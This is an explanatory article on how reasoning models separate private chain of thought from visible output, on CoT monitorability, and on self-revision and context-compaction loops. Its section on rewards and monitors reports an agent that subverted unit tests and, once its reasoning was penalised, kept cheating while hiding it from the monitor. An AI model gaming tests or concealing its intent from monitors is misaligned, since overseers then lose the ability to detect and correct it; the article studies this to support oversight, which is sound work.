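# Self-revision in language models and the line between private reasoning and public output

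## What separates a model's private reasoning from its output?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the text already in the model's input, including what the model has just written. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. Commercial developers usually have the model write its CoT in a separate channel, hide at least the raw text from users, and try to hide it from the software that scores the model's work. Text in that channel is the model's private reasoning. Everything else the model writes, including messages, files and the final answer, is visible output.

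The distinction matters for safety because private reasoning can serve as evidence. A program that reads it can sometimes catch an agent (a model that works through many turns, using tools and reading the results) planning to cheat when its actions look normal. This evidence is only good if the model reasons candidly, and developers have tried to preserve that candour by neither rewarding nor penalising what the reasoning contains. Self-revision loops, in which agents draft, criticise, summarise and rewrite their own work, complicate this because the text they produce is both output that a grader may score and material for the model's later thinking. It is an open question whether private reasoning can remain separate from public output in these loops.

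### One stream, several channels

The model produces a single stream of text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes that reasoning traces "really are just text" and that the model has learned to write into a scratchpad before answering. Special marker tokens show the surrounding software where one part stops and the next begins.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their chat format, called harmony, assigns every message the model writes to a channel. The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, the commentary channel carries calls to tools, and the final channel carries the answer for the user. In the card's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the developer has supplied a function that looks up current weather. The model opens the analysis channel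 with a marker, writes briefly that it needs the weather function, and closes the message with another marker. It then opens the commentary channel, names the function, gives the city in a structured format, and ends with a marker that signals the software to run the call.

Under OpenAI's guide to the format, quoted in the Hugging Face discussion *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, the model may also use the commentary channel to write a "preamble" telling the user which tools it is about to call. A plan can therefore appear as private reasoning in one channel or as a message to the user in another.

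The model card describes channels as marking the "intended visibility" of a message, but the actual visibility can differ. Ronacher calls the destination of reasoning tokens a learned convention, and reports that some older models, with their reasoning switched off, put their working into a tool call instead. The software that separates the channels can also fail. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b opened an analysis channel in all 1,000 responses even with reasoning switched off. The paper's scoring program separated the channels only when reasoning had been requested, so it scored reasoning and answer as one block and failed to parse 95 of the responses to logic questions. In a benchmark, this bug lowers the measured accuracy somewhat, but in a training run it would have shown the reasoning to the grader.

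Vendors differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that AI vendors offer, OpenAI's reasoning models give developers summaries and withhold the raw text. Anthropic can return the full text or a model-written summary, but omits the reasoning by default for some of its strongest models. One reason to withhold raw reasoning is that, as OpenAI warns, it can contain hallucinated material and language outside the company's policies. Another is that rival developers could train their own models on it. Whether the reasoning stays candid depends on whether its appearance affects training, so hiding it from users is not enough.

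### Rewards, graders and monitors

Reasoning models acquire their habits largely through reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a task and samples several responses. A grader, either a program or another model, scores each one, and the score becomes the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task and three of them pass the unit tests, small programs that check whether code returns the right results. The policy gradient, the rule for adjusting the weights, favours every token in the three passing attempts, including the reasoning that came before the code, even though the tests checked only the code.

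A monitor also reads the model's text or actions, but its verdict does not set the reward. It can raise an alarm, block an action or send a case to a human. The same program can serve as a monitor or be used to set the reward, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an example. OpenAI gave an agent in training a partly written code repository and told it to make all the unit tests pass. The agent alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files, while an older model, GPT-4o, monitored it. GPT-4o was good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, and much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions, because the agent often wrote plainly that it was going to hack.

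OpenAI then used the monitor as a grader, lowering the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than an agent trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In this experiment the monitor saw only the reasoning, so the result isolates the effect of penalising thoughts. A monitor that also saw the file edits might have done better. Even so, this result is the main empirical reason for the policy that several developers have since endorsed.

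### The case for ungraded reasoning

The policy is to avoid applying optimization pressure to the chain of thought. Optimization pressure is any process that makes text with some property more likely because that text scored better. OpenAI applied no direct optimization pressure to the reasoning of the gpt-oss models, so that others could build monitors for it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the positive argument by comparing reasoning models with older chat models prompted to "think step by step". A chat model's step-by-step working was part of its answer and had to meet the same standards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many leading laboratories, gives a similar reason for trusting such working less, which is that it is selected to look helpful and harmless like any other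 output. OpenAI argues that reasoning models differ in two ways. First, training never penalizes the contents of the scratchpad, so the model has no incentive to make them look good. Second, training in effect searches for chains of thought that help the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the scratchpad should contain the reasoning that led to the answer.

OpenAI compares the scratchpad to a person's private thoughts, which nobody can punish, but the argument works without the comparison. If no reward depends on whether the reasoning sounds honest, cautious or polite, the reward doesn't directly select for reasoning that sounds that way. A plan to cheat can therefore remain in the scratchpad as long as it helps the model earn reward.

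The policy tries to protect monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone or relied on a hint. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, because a more capable monitor can extract more from the same text and some agents write text that reveals less. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, which requires the written reasoning to match the computation the model actually performed. A chain of thought can omit much of that computation and still give a monitor enough information to predict the behaviour in question.

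The evidence up to the end of 2025 was encouraging. Across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked better than monitoring its actions and answers alone in almost every setting. Monitorability did not fall much over two large reinforcement learning runs. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about what they had done, the monitor got more information if it could read the reasoning behind the reply than if it saw only the reply, so at least in those models, the reasoning was more candid than the reply.

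Developers have since reported that newer models are harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects their statements. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which can also do many more tasks with no chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible. Davies and Bearman list the conditions that monitoring depends on. The reasoning must exist, be necessary for hard tasks, be readable, and match the model's computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it would from actions alone. Leaving reasoning ungraded mostly helps the text match the computation, and does little when a model can finish the task without writing anything down.

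Not everyone agrees that reasoning is best left unsupervised. Korbak and colleagues allow that supervising it might make models reason more safely. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a further round of training that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. The scoring doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. If the method also works on frontier models, leaving the scratchpad ungraded will look like one of several ways to keep reasoning informative.

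### A strong assumption and a weak one

The policy supports both a weak claim, that no grader reads the scratchpad, and a strong claim, that no optimization pressure reaches it. People easily confuse the two.

The weak form is a fact about software, so a developer can check it by tracing which text each grader receives. That check can fail. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concerns OpenAI models whose reasoning was accidentally graded. Inspecting the grader's inputs can't establish the strong form, because it is a claim about what training does to a model.

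The strong form of the claim, that private reasoning is under no optimization pressure, was never literally true. OpenAI's second argument is that training searches for useful reasoning, and such a search is itself optimization pressure. Korbak and colleagues likewise describe the chain of thought as "optimized indirectly" by its contribution to a highly rewarded answer. A monitor needs a more careful version of the claim, which is that training pushes the scratchpad to be useful but not to look good.

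Grading only a model's output may not keep training pressure off its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list several sources of this indirect pressure. The reasoning and the answer come from the same weights, or many of the same weights, so training the answers to score well may shift the reasoning too. Human raters who see the chain of thought may be influenced by it when they judge the answer, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn the same bias. OpenAI adds that a model may reach high-scoring answers more easily if it avoids lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring ones. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists the mere fact that one model produces both texts as a threat.

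How much a clean chain of thought tells us about whether a model cheated depends on which of the two forms holds. If the reasoning is under no pressure to look good, the absence of any sign of cheating is some evidence that the model didn't cheat, at least on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning. If only the weak form holds, training on outputs may have made the reasoning look clean.

### A draft, a critique and a revision

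The assumption that private reasoning is separate from output is at least easy to state when a model answers a single question. Suppose a user asks for a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings. The model reasons in private, perhaps noting that it could write special cases for the tests it expects, and then writes the function. The grader runs the tests on the function, and nothing flows back into the reasoning.

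Now give the same task to an agent with instructions to check its own work:

1. **Draft.** The agent reasons privately and saves a first version of the function to a file.
2. **Self-critique.** It reviews the draft in a visible message. The review points out that the code fails to merge bookings that meet at midnight, and calls the rest clear and complete.
3. **Revision.** It rereads the file and the review, reasons privately again, and rewrites the function.

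The gpt-oss models can already interleave reasoning, tool calls, messages to the user and final answers. OpenAI's *Cookbook*, a collection of guides for developers, lists iterative repair loops with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, among its popular entries.

The critique appears in the visible output, where a grader may score it along with the code, perhaps because the developer wants reviews that read well. It is also reasoning, since the model uses it to work out what to do next. The best argument for expecting reasoning to show up in text applies to visible output as well as to the scratchpad. Korbak and colleagues point out that a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and that results from the later layers can return to the earlier ones only as written tokens. Long chains of serial reasoning must therefore pass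 through text. A token in a review or a file can carry an intermediate result just as well as one in the scratchpad, provided the model reads it again.

In the revision step, the model's private reasoning starts from a review that it may have learned to write for a grader's approval. If training has pushed reviews towards sounding confident, the model begins its scratchpad with a confident review already in context. Where the software strips old reasoning between turns, that review may be the only surviving record of what the model worked out earlier. The weak form of the assumption still holds, because no grader has read the scratchpad, but the strong form is much harder to defend.

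The boundary between private reasoning and output may still exist. For example, a model can reread a flattering code review and write in its private reasoning that the review missed a bug. A monitor with access to both texts could then see a contradiction that neither text shows alone. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

Pressure on the output could affect the reasoning in three ways. First, within a single run, the model reads its own earlier output and continues from it, with no change to its weights. Second, during training, rewards for the output change the weights that also produce the reasoning. Third, text that one model wrote becomes training data for a later model. On the third, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-generated data can increase CoT controllability,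 meaning how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to, and that reinforcement learning can do the same.

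## How do models revise their own work, and does it help?

In 2023, before reasoning models had separate scratchpads, researchers were testing loops in which a model drafts, critiques and revises its work. How much it matters that critiques appear in the visible output depends on whether they change what the model does next.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the revision loop as an algorithm that needs one model and three prompts, each containing a few worked examples.

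1. **Generate.** The model reads the first prompt and the task, and writes a draft.
2. **Give feedback.** The same model reads the feedback prompt, the task and the latest draft, and writes comments on the draft.
3. **Stop or continue.** The software applies a stopping rule. The rule can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a score that the model gave the draft. If the rule says stop, the latest draft is the final output.
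4. **Refine.** Otherwise the model reads the refinement prompt, the task, and every draft and comment so far. It writes a new draft, and the loop returns to step 2.

The refining step has the longest input. With ‖ for joining texts end to end, the paper writes it as

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

where M is the model, p_refine the prompt, x the task, yₜ draft number t and fbₜ the feedback on that draft. The history is there so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The weights never change, so anything the model gains from one round to the next has to reach it as text.

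The prompts called for feedback that named a specific fault and proposed a specific change. In one example, the task was to speed up a program that summed the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model identified the loop as the problem and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

Madaan and colleagues tested three models, all long since superseded, on seven tasks, allowing at most four rounds of revision. The scores below are percentages before and after revision.

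| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
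| Writing text that uses 20–30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Solving maths word problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The largest gains came on tasks where people or GPT-4 chose the version they preferred, and a judge's score can rise without the text getting better. Feedback and revision brought almost no gain on maths, where each answer is right or wrong. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths problems. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

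The model was better at making changes than at identifying which changes were needed. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases from the maths and code-speed tasks in which feedback and revision had failed to improve the draft. The feedback mislocated the error in 33% of these cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model revised the draft badly.

### Reflexion

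Self-Refine improves a single piece of text. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to agents that can retry a task after failing. A language model, called the actor, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often just as a pass or a fail. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The software stores this reflection, resets the task and includes the stored reflections in the actor's input for the next attempt. It kept only the latest one to three reflections because models of the time couldn't read long inputs.

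One of the test environments, AlfWorld, is a text game set in a house. In one game the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug on the first desk, left to look for a lamp, and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp had been on the first desk and planned to go there first next time. On the second attempt it did so, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

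Given up to 12 attempts per game, agents with Reflexion completed 130 of 134 games, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of agents that retried without reflecting. The method raised scores by 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%.

All of these loops relied on some outside help to judge attempts. AlfWorld signals when a task is complete, and a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating itself or had taken more than 30 actions. On HotPotQA, the software compared each answer with the correct one between attempts. On the programming problems, the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them.

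Poor tests could make the loop harmful. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, GPT-4 scored 77.1% with Reflexion and 80.1% without it. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, so the loop often stopped too early. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. The score stayed at 60% with tests but no written reflection, and fell to 52% with reflection but no tests. Without tests, the agent had no way to detect when a program already worked, and it kept making harmful edits.

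### Revision without an outside signal

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its answer using only what it already knows.

Some earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right, and accuracy could only stay level or rise. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains, then tested models without using the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the software stopped at correct answers. When the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two on the same benchmark, though on a sample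 of only 200 questions. Every model they tested this way scored lower after two rounds than with its first answers, on every benchmark.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The extra prompt asking a model to find problems can also lead it to abandon a good answer. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. The researchers attributed the drop to wrong options that looked plausible enough for the model to switch to when asked to find problems.

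Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's best results, on a task that asked the model to use 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt didn't clearly ask the model to use all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones, so the loop was mostly supplying an instruction that the first prompt lacked. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in one attempt, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported with the loop. Running the loop on these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

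Huang and colleagues accepted that revision could improve a response's style or safety, since a model can often detect an inappropriate response even when it can't find an error in its own reasoning.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often the first answer was right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect of one revision as

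change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the share of first answers that are right, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. As A rises, there is less to repair and more to spoil. If nine in ten first answers are right, revision must repair wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones just to break even.

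Two of Zhang's results show how much a model's starting accuracy affects whether revision helps. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points because it started at 17.4% accuracy, while the larger one started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points. Across 29 open-weight models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. On BoolQ, prompts that pressed models harder to switch answers did more harm.

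Some apparent self-correction may come from having more tokens to reason with. In one of Zhang's tests, a reasoning model was limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens, and about half of its first attempts hit that limit before finishing. A second pass gives such a model both more tokens and a chance to reconsider, so it is hard to tell which one led to a repair.

Whether revision helps also depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without outside feedback and found that revision improved scores on most benchmarks. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Such an assignment can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision turned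 a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of these problems, compared with as much as 13.25% on two broader reasoning benchmarks. The models could also revise too much. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score.

Open-ended work is harder to check. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passed only if it met them all. Over five turns of unaided revision, the models' scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. It reached 94.7% when the researchers told it which criteria it had failed, and 75.8% when they showed it the checklist but not how to revise. Some of that gap may be due to missing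 information, because a checklist can contain requirements that the question didn't state. Even so, the results fit Self-Refine's failures two years earlier, in which models could fix a fault but often couldn't find it.

### Reflection inside the scratchpad

Reasoning models often check their work before they answer, even without an external loop prompting them to revise. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to find every candidate answer in the reasoning. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

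More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on examples with different amounts of reflection. Training on the most reflection made the models about four points more accurate than training on the least. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction of wrong ones. Training on text that looks like self-correction can therefore help a model even when the text corrects nothing.

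This method misses repairs that a model makes before its first answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for such repairs in *ReasoningFlow*, using language models to divide 1,260 reasoning traces into small steps and label how each step related to earlier ones. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a final answer about 6 times. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer.

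The two findings are compatible. If a model catches a slip in its third line and reaches the right answer in its tenth, Kang and colleagues record a correct first answer, followed by reflection that doesn't change it. Models seem to correct themselves mostly while they are still working, and much less after they have reached an answer. Both studies used open-weight models well behind today's frontier, and the first covered only mathematics, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

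### Loops with a separate critic

The most successful recent revision loops make criticism a separate step. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes one built for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A second prompt then tells the same model to act only as a verifier, checking every step and listing faults in a bug report without repairing them. After an optional review to remove false alarms from the report, the model uses it to revise the solution, and the verifier checks the new version.

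*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the strict stopping rule used in a rerun of the pipeline, which accepts a solution after five passed checks, stops after ten failed checks in a row, and runs for at most 30 iterations. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. When each model wrote 32 solutions and selected the best one, the scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critique, because the pipeline could use far more computation, but it does show that a loop can help on hard reasoning problems without outside feedback on whether a proof is right.

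The same design is now used in research mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it. The writing agent keeps its working history from round to round. The referee starts afresh each time and sees only the written proof and its references because, in Liu's view, models accept their own proofs as correct and "self-checking suppresses errors only mildly." The loop ends when a referee finds no errors or gaps.

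In Liu's examples, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. On a conjecture in number theory, GPT-6 Astra alone needed many rounds of human guidance, but in a Rethlas loop with a stricter verifier it found a correct proof automatically. Liu works on these systems and chose the examples. Rethlas can also search the mathematical literature, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the verifier.

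A single loop still has limits. On a harder problem about matroids, abstract structures in combinatorics, Rethlas produced drafts in three runs, but its own referee accepted none of them. Liu points out that the system follows one line of attack at a time and that the author has to reread the entire draft in every round. A larger system, in which several agents share a store of verified facts, solved the problem in about five days. Critics also miss errors. Three leading models reviewed a number theory proof for 12 rounds and found no errors, but a specialised checking system then found one.

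"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (Huang et al., 2023) left open whether later models could, and the question has since narrowed to when revision helps. Asking a model to recheck a finished answer is still unreliable, especially when the answer was probably right. Revision helps more when the model can check the work against explicit conditions, or when a separate critic with strict instructions reads it without seeing the context in which it was written.

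### The critique as reasoning

In an exchange that Huang and colleagues print in full, GPT-3.5 reasons through a word problem in its critique. Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. Each bag costs $2, so the correct total is 16 × 0.75 × $2, or $24. The first three rows of the table paraphrase the real exchange. The second round is hypothetical and shows what could happen if the software ran the loop again with no sign that the answer was already right.

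| Round | Kind of text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Draft | Four of the 16 guests won't come, which leaves 12. At 0.75 bags each, that makes 9 bags, or $18. |
| 1 | Critique | Using 0.75 bags per guest was a mistake. Three-quarters of the 16 guests will come, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24. |
| 1 | Revision | The same text as the critique, followed by the final answer, $24. |
| 2 | Critique | The answer makes no allowance for the guests who stay away. Three-quarters of 12 bags is 9 bags. |
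| 2 | Revision | Nine bags cost $18. |

GPT-3.5 misdiagnosed the draft's mistake in its real critique. The question gives the figure of 0.75, and the draft's mistake was to allow for the absent guests twice. The model still reached the right total in the critique, then copied the critique word for word into the revision and added a last line. All the new reasoning in that round was in the critique, which the model had written as an ordinary reply.

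GPT-3.5 had no scratchpad, so it could reason only in its visible output. A current model can think privately before it writes a critique, and the critique may then be only a short report of that thinking. But in a loop like Huang and Yang's, the next step reads that report. Huang and Yang split the work into steps partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query and almost always used them all on its first attempt. Their second step "effectively injects another budget of reasoning tokens", which the model uses to work on the solution it has just written, so the visible solution connects one round of private reasoning to the next.

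That link is text written for a reader. Huang and Yang prompt the model for a proof without internal commentary, alternative approaches or failed attempts. This makes sense for a proof, but it means that the model continues its work from a tidied account. Rethlas withholds the author's reasoning from the referee so that it doesn't distract the referee.

Drafts, bug reports and stored reflections are intermediate output, meaning visible text that a model writes during a task and later rereads. In their 2023 paper on Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues suggested that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intent before it used a tool. Reflexion didn't train the model on those reflections. If a system rewarded a model for how its reflections sounded, they would be weaker evidence of its intent.

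When a model writes a critique and then a revision, the critique didn't necessarily cause the revision. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that the links between steps in a model's text didn't match the causal links they measured inside the model. Changing the critique and measuring the effect gives better evidence, and Madaan and colleagues did this with ChatGPT. In a sentiment task, ChatGPT scored 43.2% when it revised its work with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero with none. In a task that involved speeding up code, removing the feedback only lowered the score from 27.5% to 24.8%, so how much the model relied on its critique depended heavily on the task.

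## Where does an agent's reasoning go over many turns?

A loop like Self-Refine lasts a few rounds, and the model rereads every draft and comment. Coding agents work for much longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 154 turns per problem for one coding model on a set of software repairs. Rereading such a history in full takes a lot of computation, and the history can outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The software around the model therefore applies a retention rule, which determines what earlier text stays in the model's input on later turns. These rules often treat private reasoning differently from visible output, so they affect which of the two the model can build on.

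### What stays in the input

A model has access to its earlier text only if the software sends that text again. When an agent calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, with or without the model's earlier reasoning.

Most vendors distinguish between reasoning from the current turn and reasoning from older turns. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, defines a turn as lasting until the model finishes its response to the user, however many tools it calls. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model's first thoughts, its call to a weather tool, the result and the reply all belong to one turn. The customer's program must send the thoughts back unchanged with the tool's result, because the model is still working on the same response.

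Models differ in whether they keep those thoughts when the user sends another message. Anthropic's older models keep only the thinking from the turn in progress. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and their successors keep the thinking from all earlier turns by default, as do the Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. A programmer in *Responses API Context Management*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes earlier guidance that reasoning from older turns would not reach the model even if the program sent it. OpenAI now tells programmers to send back every item the model produced, and some of its models have a setting that restores the available reasoning from all earlier turns.

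*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models reason at every turn, but that their chat templates, which assemble the model's input, by default remove the reasoning from earlier turns and keep the replies.

Sometimes reasoning disappears because of how a program connects to the model. In a November 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Chinese developer MiniMax called it essential for agents to carry reasoning forward between steps. MiniMax complained that one widely used programming interface had no way to send reasoning back to the model, and that many applications left it out even when using another interface that allowed it. Hosting companies may also offer a choice, as Fireworks AI does with a setting that controls whether a model receives its reasoning from earlier turns. Two agents built on the same model can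 therefore have different access to their earlier reasoning.

Even when the model keeps its reasoning, the customer may be unable to read it. *Beyond Training* lists the full text among Anthropic's options, but no setting returns the raw chain of thought under Anthropic's current rules. The customer gets an encrypted copy to send back and, if they ask for it, a summary that a different model wrote.

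On its newest models, Anthropic also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a program changes an earlier message, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to drop the reasoning that came after the change. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people were editing conversations to extract hidden reasoning and train rival models on it. Switching models can also cause reasoning to be lost, since Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning. When reasoning is dropped or lost, the model continues from the visible messages and tool calls alone.

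### Compaction

A model that keeps all its reasoning fills its context window sooner. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how Claude writes the summary on the company's servers, either when the customer's program asks for one or when the input reaches a set length. The program can keep the last few turns word for word, but whether those turns keep their reasoning depends on the method. If a customer uses their own summariser with a model that checks for changes, the reasoning in the remaining turns fails the check.

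Anthropic's *Context editing* includes the default instructions for a version of compaction that runs in the customer's program. The model has to write a summary that will let "you (or another instance of yourself)" resume the work. The summary should cover the user's request and preferences, the progress so far, discoveries, next steps, the reasons behind decisions, and which approaches failed and why. In Anthropic's example, an agent analysing a folder of files summarises a history of nearly 100,000 tokens in 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The summary records that the agent has analysed 52 files and found three outdated dependencies, and it lists the files still to be analysed.

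One would expect a chain of thought to contain failed approaches and the reasons for decisions. After compaction, the model may be able to find them only in the summary. In this version of Anthropic's system, the summary is ordinary text that the customer can read, so compaction can expose private reasoning. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and isn't meant for people to read.

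Most software triggers compaction at a fixed length, regardless of what the model is doing. Li and colleagues describe a search task in which the model had to establish four facts before it could name a mushroom. A badly timed summary deleted facts the model had already verified, and the model guessed the wrong mushroom. They also tracked a small Qwen model's answers to olympiad-style maths problems before and after each scheduled summary. Summarising changed the answer from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times.

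Their alternative, SelfCompact, lets the model decide when to summarise:

1. At regular intervals, the software asks the model whether this is a good moment and gives it a short list of conditions. A finished sub-task is a reason to summarise. Being stuck or halfway through a derivation is a reason to wait.
2. The model checks the conditions against its recent work, quoting evidence for each.
3. If it decides to wait, the software removes the question and the model carries on as before.
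4. If it decides to summarise, the same model writes the summary. The software deletes the rest of the history and restarts the model from the original question and the summary.

The small Qwen model scored 45.5% with SelfCompact and 41.4% with scheduled summaries, using about the same number of tokens for each. It scored 38.9% with no compaction, but used only a third as many tokens. On search tasks, SelfCompact scored five to nine points higher than no compaction and cost 30–70% less per question. Without the list of conditions to guide them, some models used the summarising tool at bad moments and others hardly used it. Even with the list, their timing was probably far from ideal, since scheduled summaries would have reached 52.9% if the software had skipped them whenever the model's current answer was right.

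Compaction can also happen inside the chain of thought. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each one as they finished it. The software then hid the block, and the model continued from the summaries. In the training data, an average block of 1,150 tokens became a summary of 194. Accuracy fell modestly. Qwen3-32B scored 72.6% on the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 75.2% without the method.

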